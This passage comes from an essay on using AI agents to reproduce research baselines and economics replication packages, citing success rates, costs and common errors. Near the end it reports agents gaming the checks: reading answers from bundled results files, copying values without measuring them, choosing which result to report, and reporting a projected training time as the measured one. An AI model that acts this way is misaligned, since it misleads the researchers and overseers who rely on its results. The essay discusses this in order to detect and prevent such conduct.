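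The same study included a small randomized experiment with 20 machine-learning and social science papers. People who worked with an agent finished in less than half the time. A fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit unfinished, while none of the sessions with one did.

Wang and colleagues give an idea of what rerunning a baseline costs. They had four AI agents rerun experiments from 36 papers, using only the 1,029 scores that people had already reproduced. With the released code, the agents' success rates ranged from 67.6% to 89.2%, and model fees averaged between about $11 and $97 per paper, excluding graphics processors.

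Another agent then prepared an improved package for each paper, with repaired code, an installation procedure, scripts that launch each experiment, and a guide. The average success rate rose from 76.4% to 92.6%. Each package cost about $140 in fees, but a package for a popular debiasing baseline could save many later teams from repeating the same repairs.

The study covered only each paper's own method under its original protocol. It therefore shows that agents can help with the first steps of the procedure, but it doesn't show how well they adapt an old method to a new model or dataset.

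Agents can also check a whole literature. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language-model workflow on 4,452 replication packages (the code and data published with an article) from five economics journals. For 3,460 of them (78%), the workflow flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendices. A flag can concern a single number in an appendix, so 78% isn't the share of articles with wrong conclusions. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which sells language models.

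The workflow also tested how much the results depended on individual data points. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Debiasing researchers could use agents for similar checks, such as running a baseline under every plausible reading of an unclear description. The field would first need more complete replication packages, which many economics journals have required for years.

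The workflow made a calculation more than ten times faster in 496 articles, with similar or better accuracy. Faster code would make it easier to run a baseline repeatedly. But some of the gains came from replacing the algorithm, and a team that replaces a baseline's algorithm has to check that the scores stay the same.

Easy reruns also help when a paper and its code disagree. Wang and colleagues found 238 such contradictions, which affect 669 of the scores in their study. In one case, the learning rate (the size of each training step) was ten times larger in the code than in the paper. Wang and colleagues follow the paper and flag the difference. For a baseline, it is better to run the released code before the version described in the paper, because the released code is more likely to have produced the published score. With an agent, a team can often run both.

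The main danger is that an agent builds the baseline wrongly and no one notices. Nadgir and colleagues examined 56 failed tasks and found that the most common cause was a wrong metric or computation, with 18 cases. Fourteen of these came from a single agent framework, so the rate depends heavily on the software around the model. In Wang and colleagues' study, an agent added up four distances that it should have averaged and reported 60 instead of 15. That error is obvious next to the published 15, but a new protocol would have no published number to compare with.

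The agents' confidence is not a useful check. Nadgir and colleagues found that agents solved 93% of tasks in repeated runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and none did better than chance at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. Matching the untreated model's score is a better check, but it can't reveal a mistake in the debiasing step.

An agent can also arrive at the published number without properly reproducing it. In 20 tasks of an earlier version of CORE-Bench, agents could take shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a results file that came with the code. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the agents could see the published scores, and a separate AI auditor checked how they had obtained their results. With the released code, it rejected 173 of the weakest agent's 869 matching scores and 43 of the strongest agent's 961. It could reject a score if, for example,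 the agent had copied a value without measuring it or had chosen which result to report after seeing several.

A second AI auditor rejected only 119 and none of the same scores, so the true rate is uncertain. When people checked 818 results, they found 39 invalid. The first auditor had missed 8 of these and the second 15. In one case, an agent measured a training time of 32.5 seconds but reported 206, its projection for the full dataset. The measured times would also have counted as compatible with the paper, so the substitution could be detected only from the execution records.

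A team can reduce this risk by deleting stored results and hiding the older method's published scores from the agent until it has finished. The agent can still see the untreated model's score, which it needs to check the protocol. If it needs a debiased score to resolve an ambiguity, the team can reveal the score for one dataset and keep the others hidden until the final check. The same budget rule applies to agents as to people.

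The NeurIPS handbook makes authors responsible for everything in a paper, whatever tools they used, but it doesn't require them to document "basic code assistance". Some authors might take that to include an agent's reimplementation of a baseline. Readers still need to know about the reimplementation, so the table should mark the baseline's row as rebuilt by an agent, and the appendix should include the agent's name and version, its instructions and the log of its guesses.
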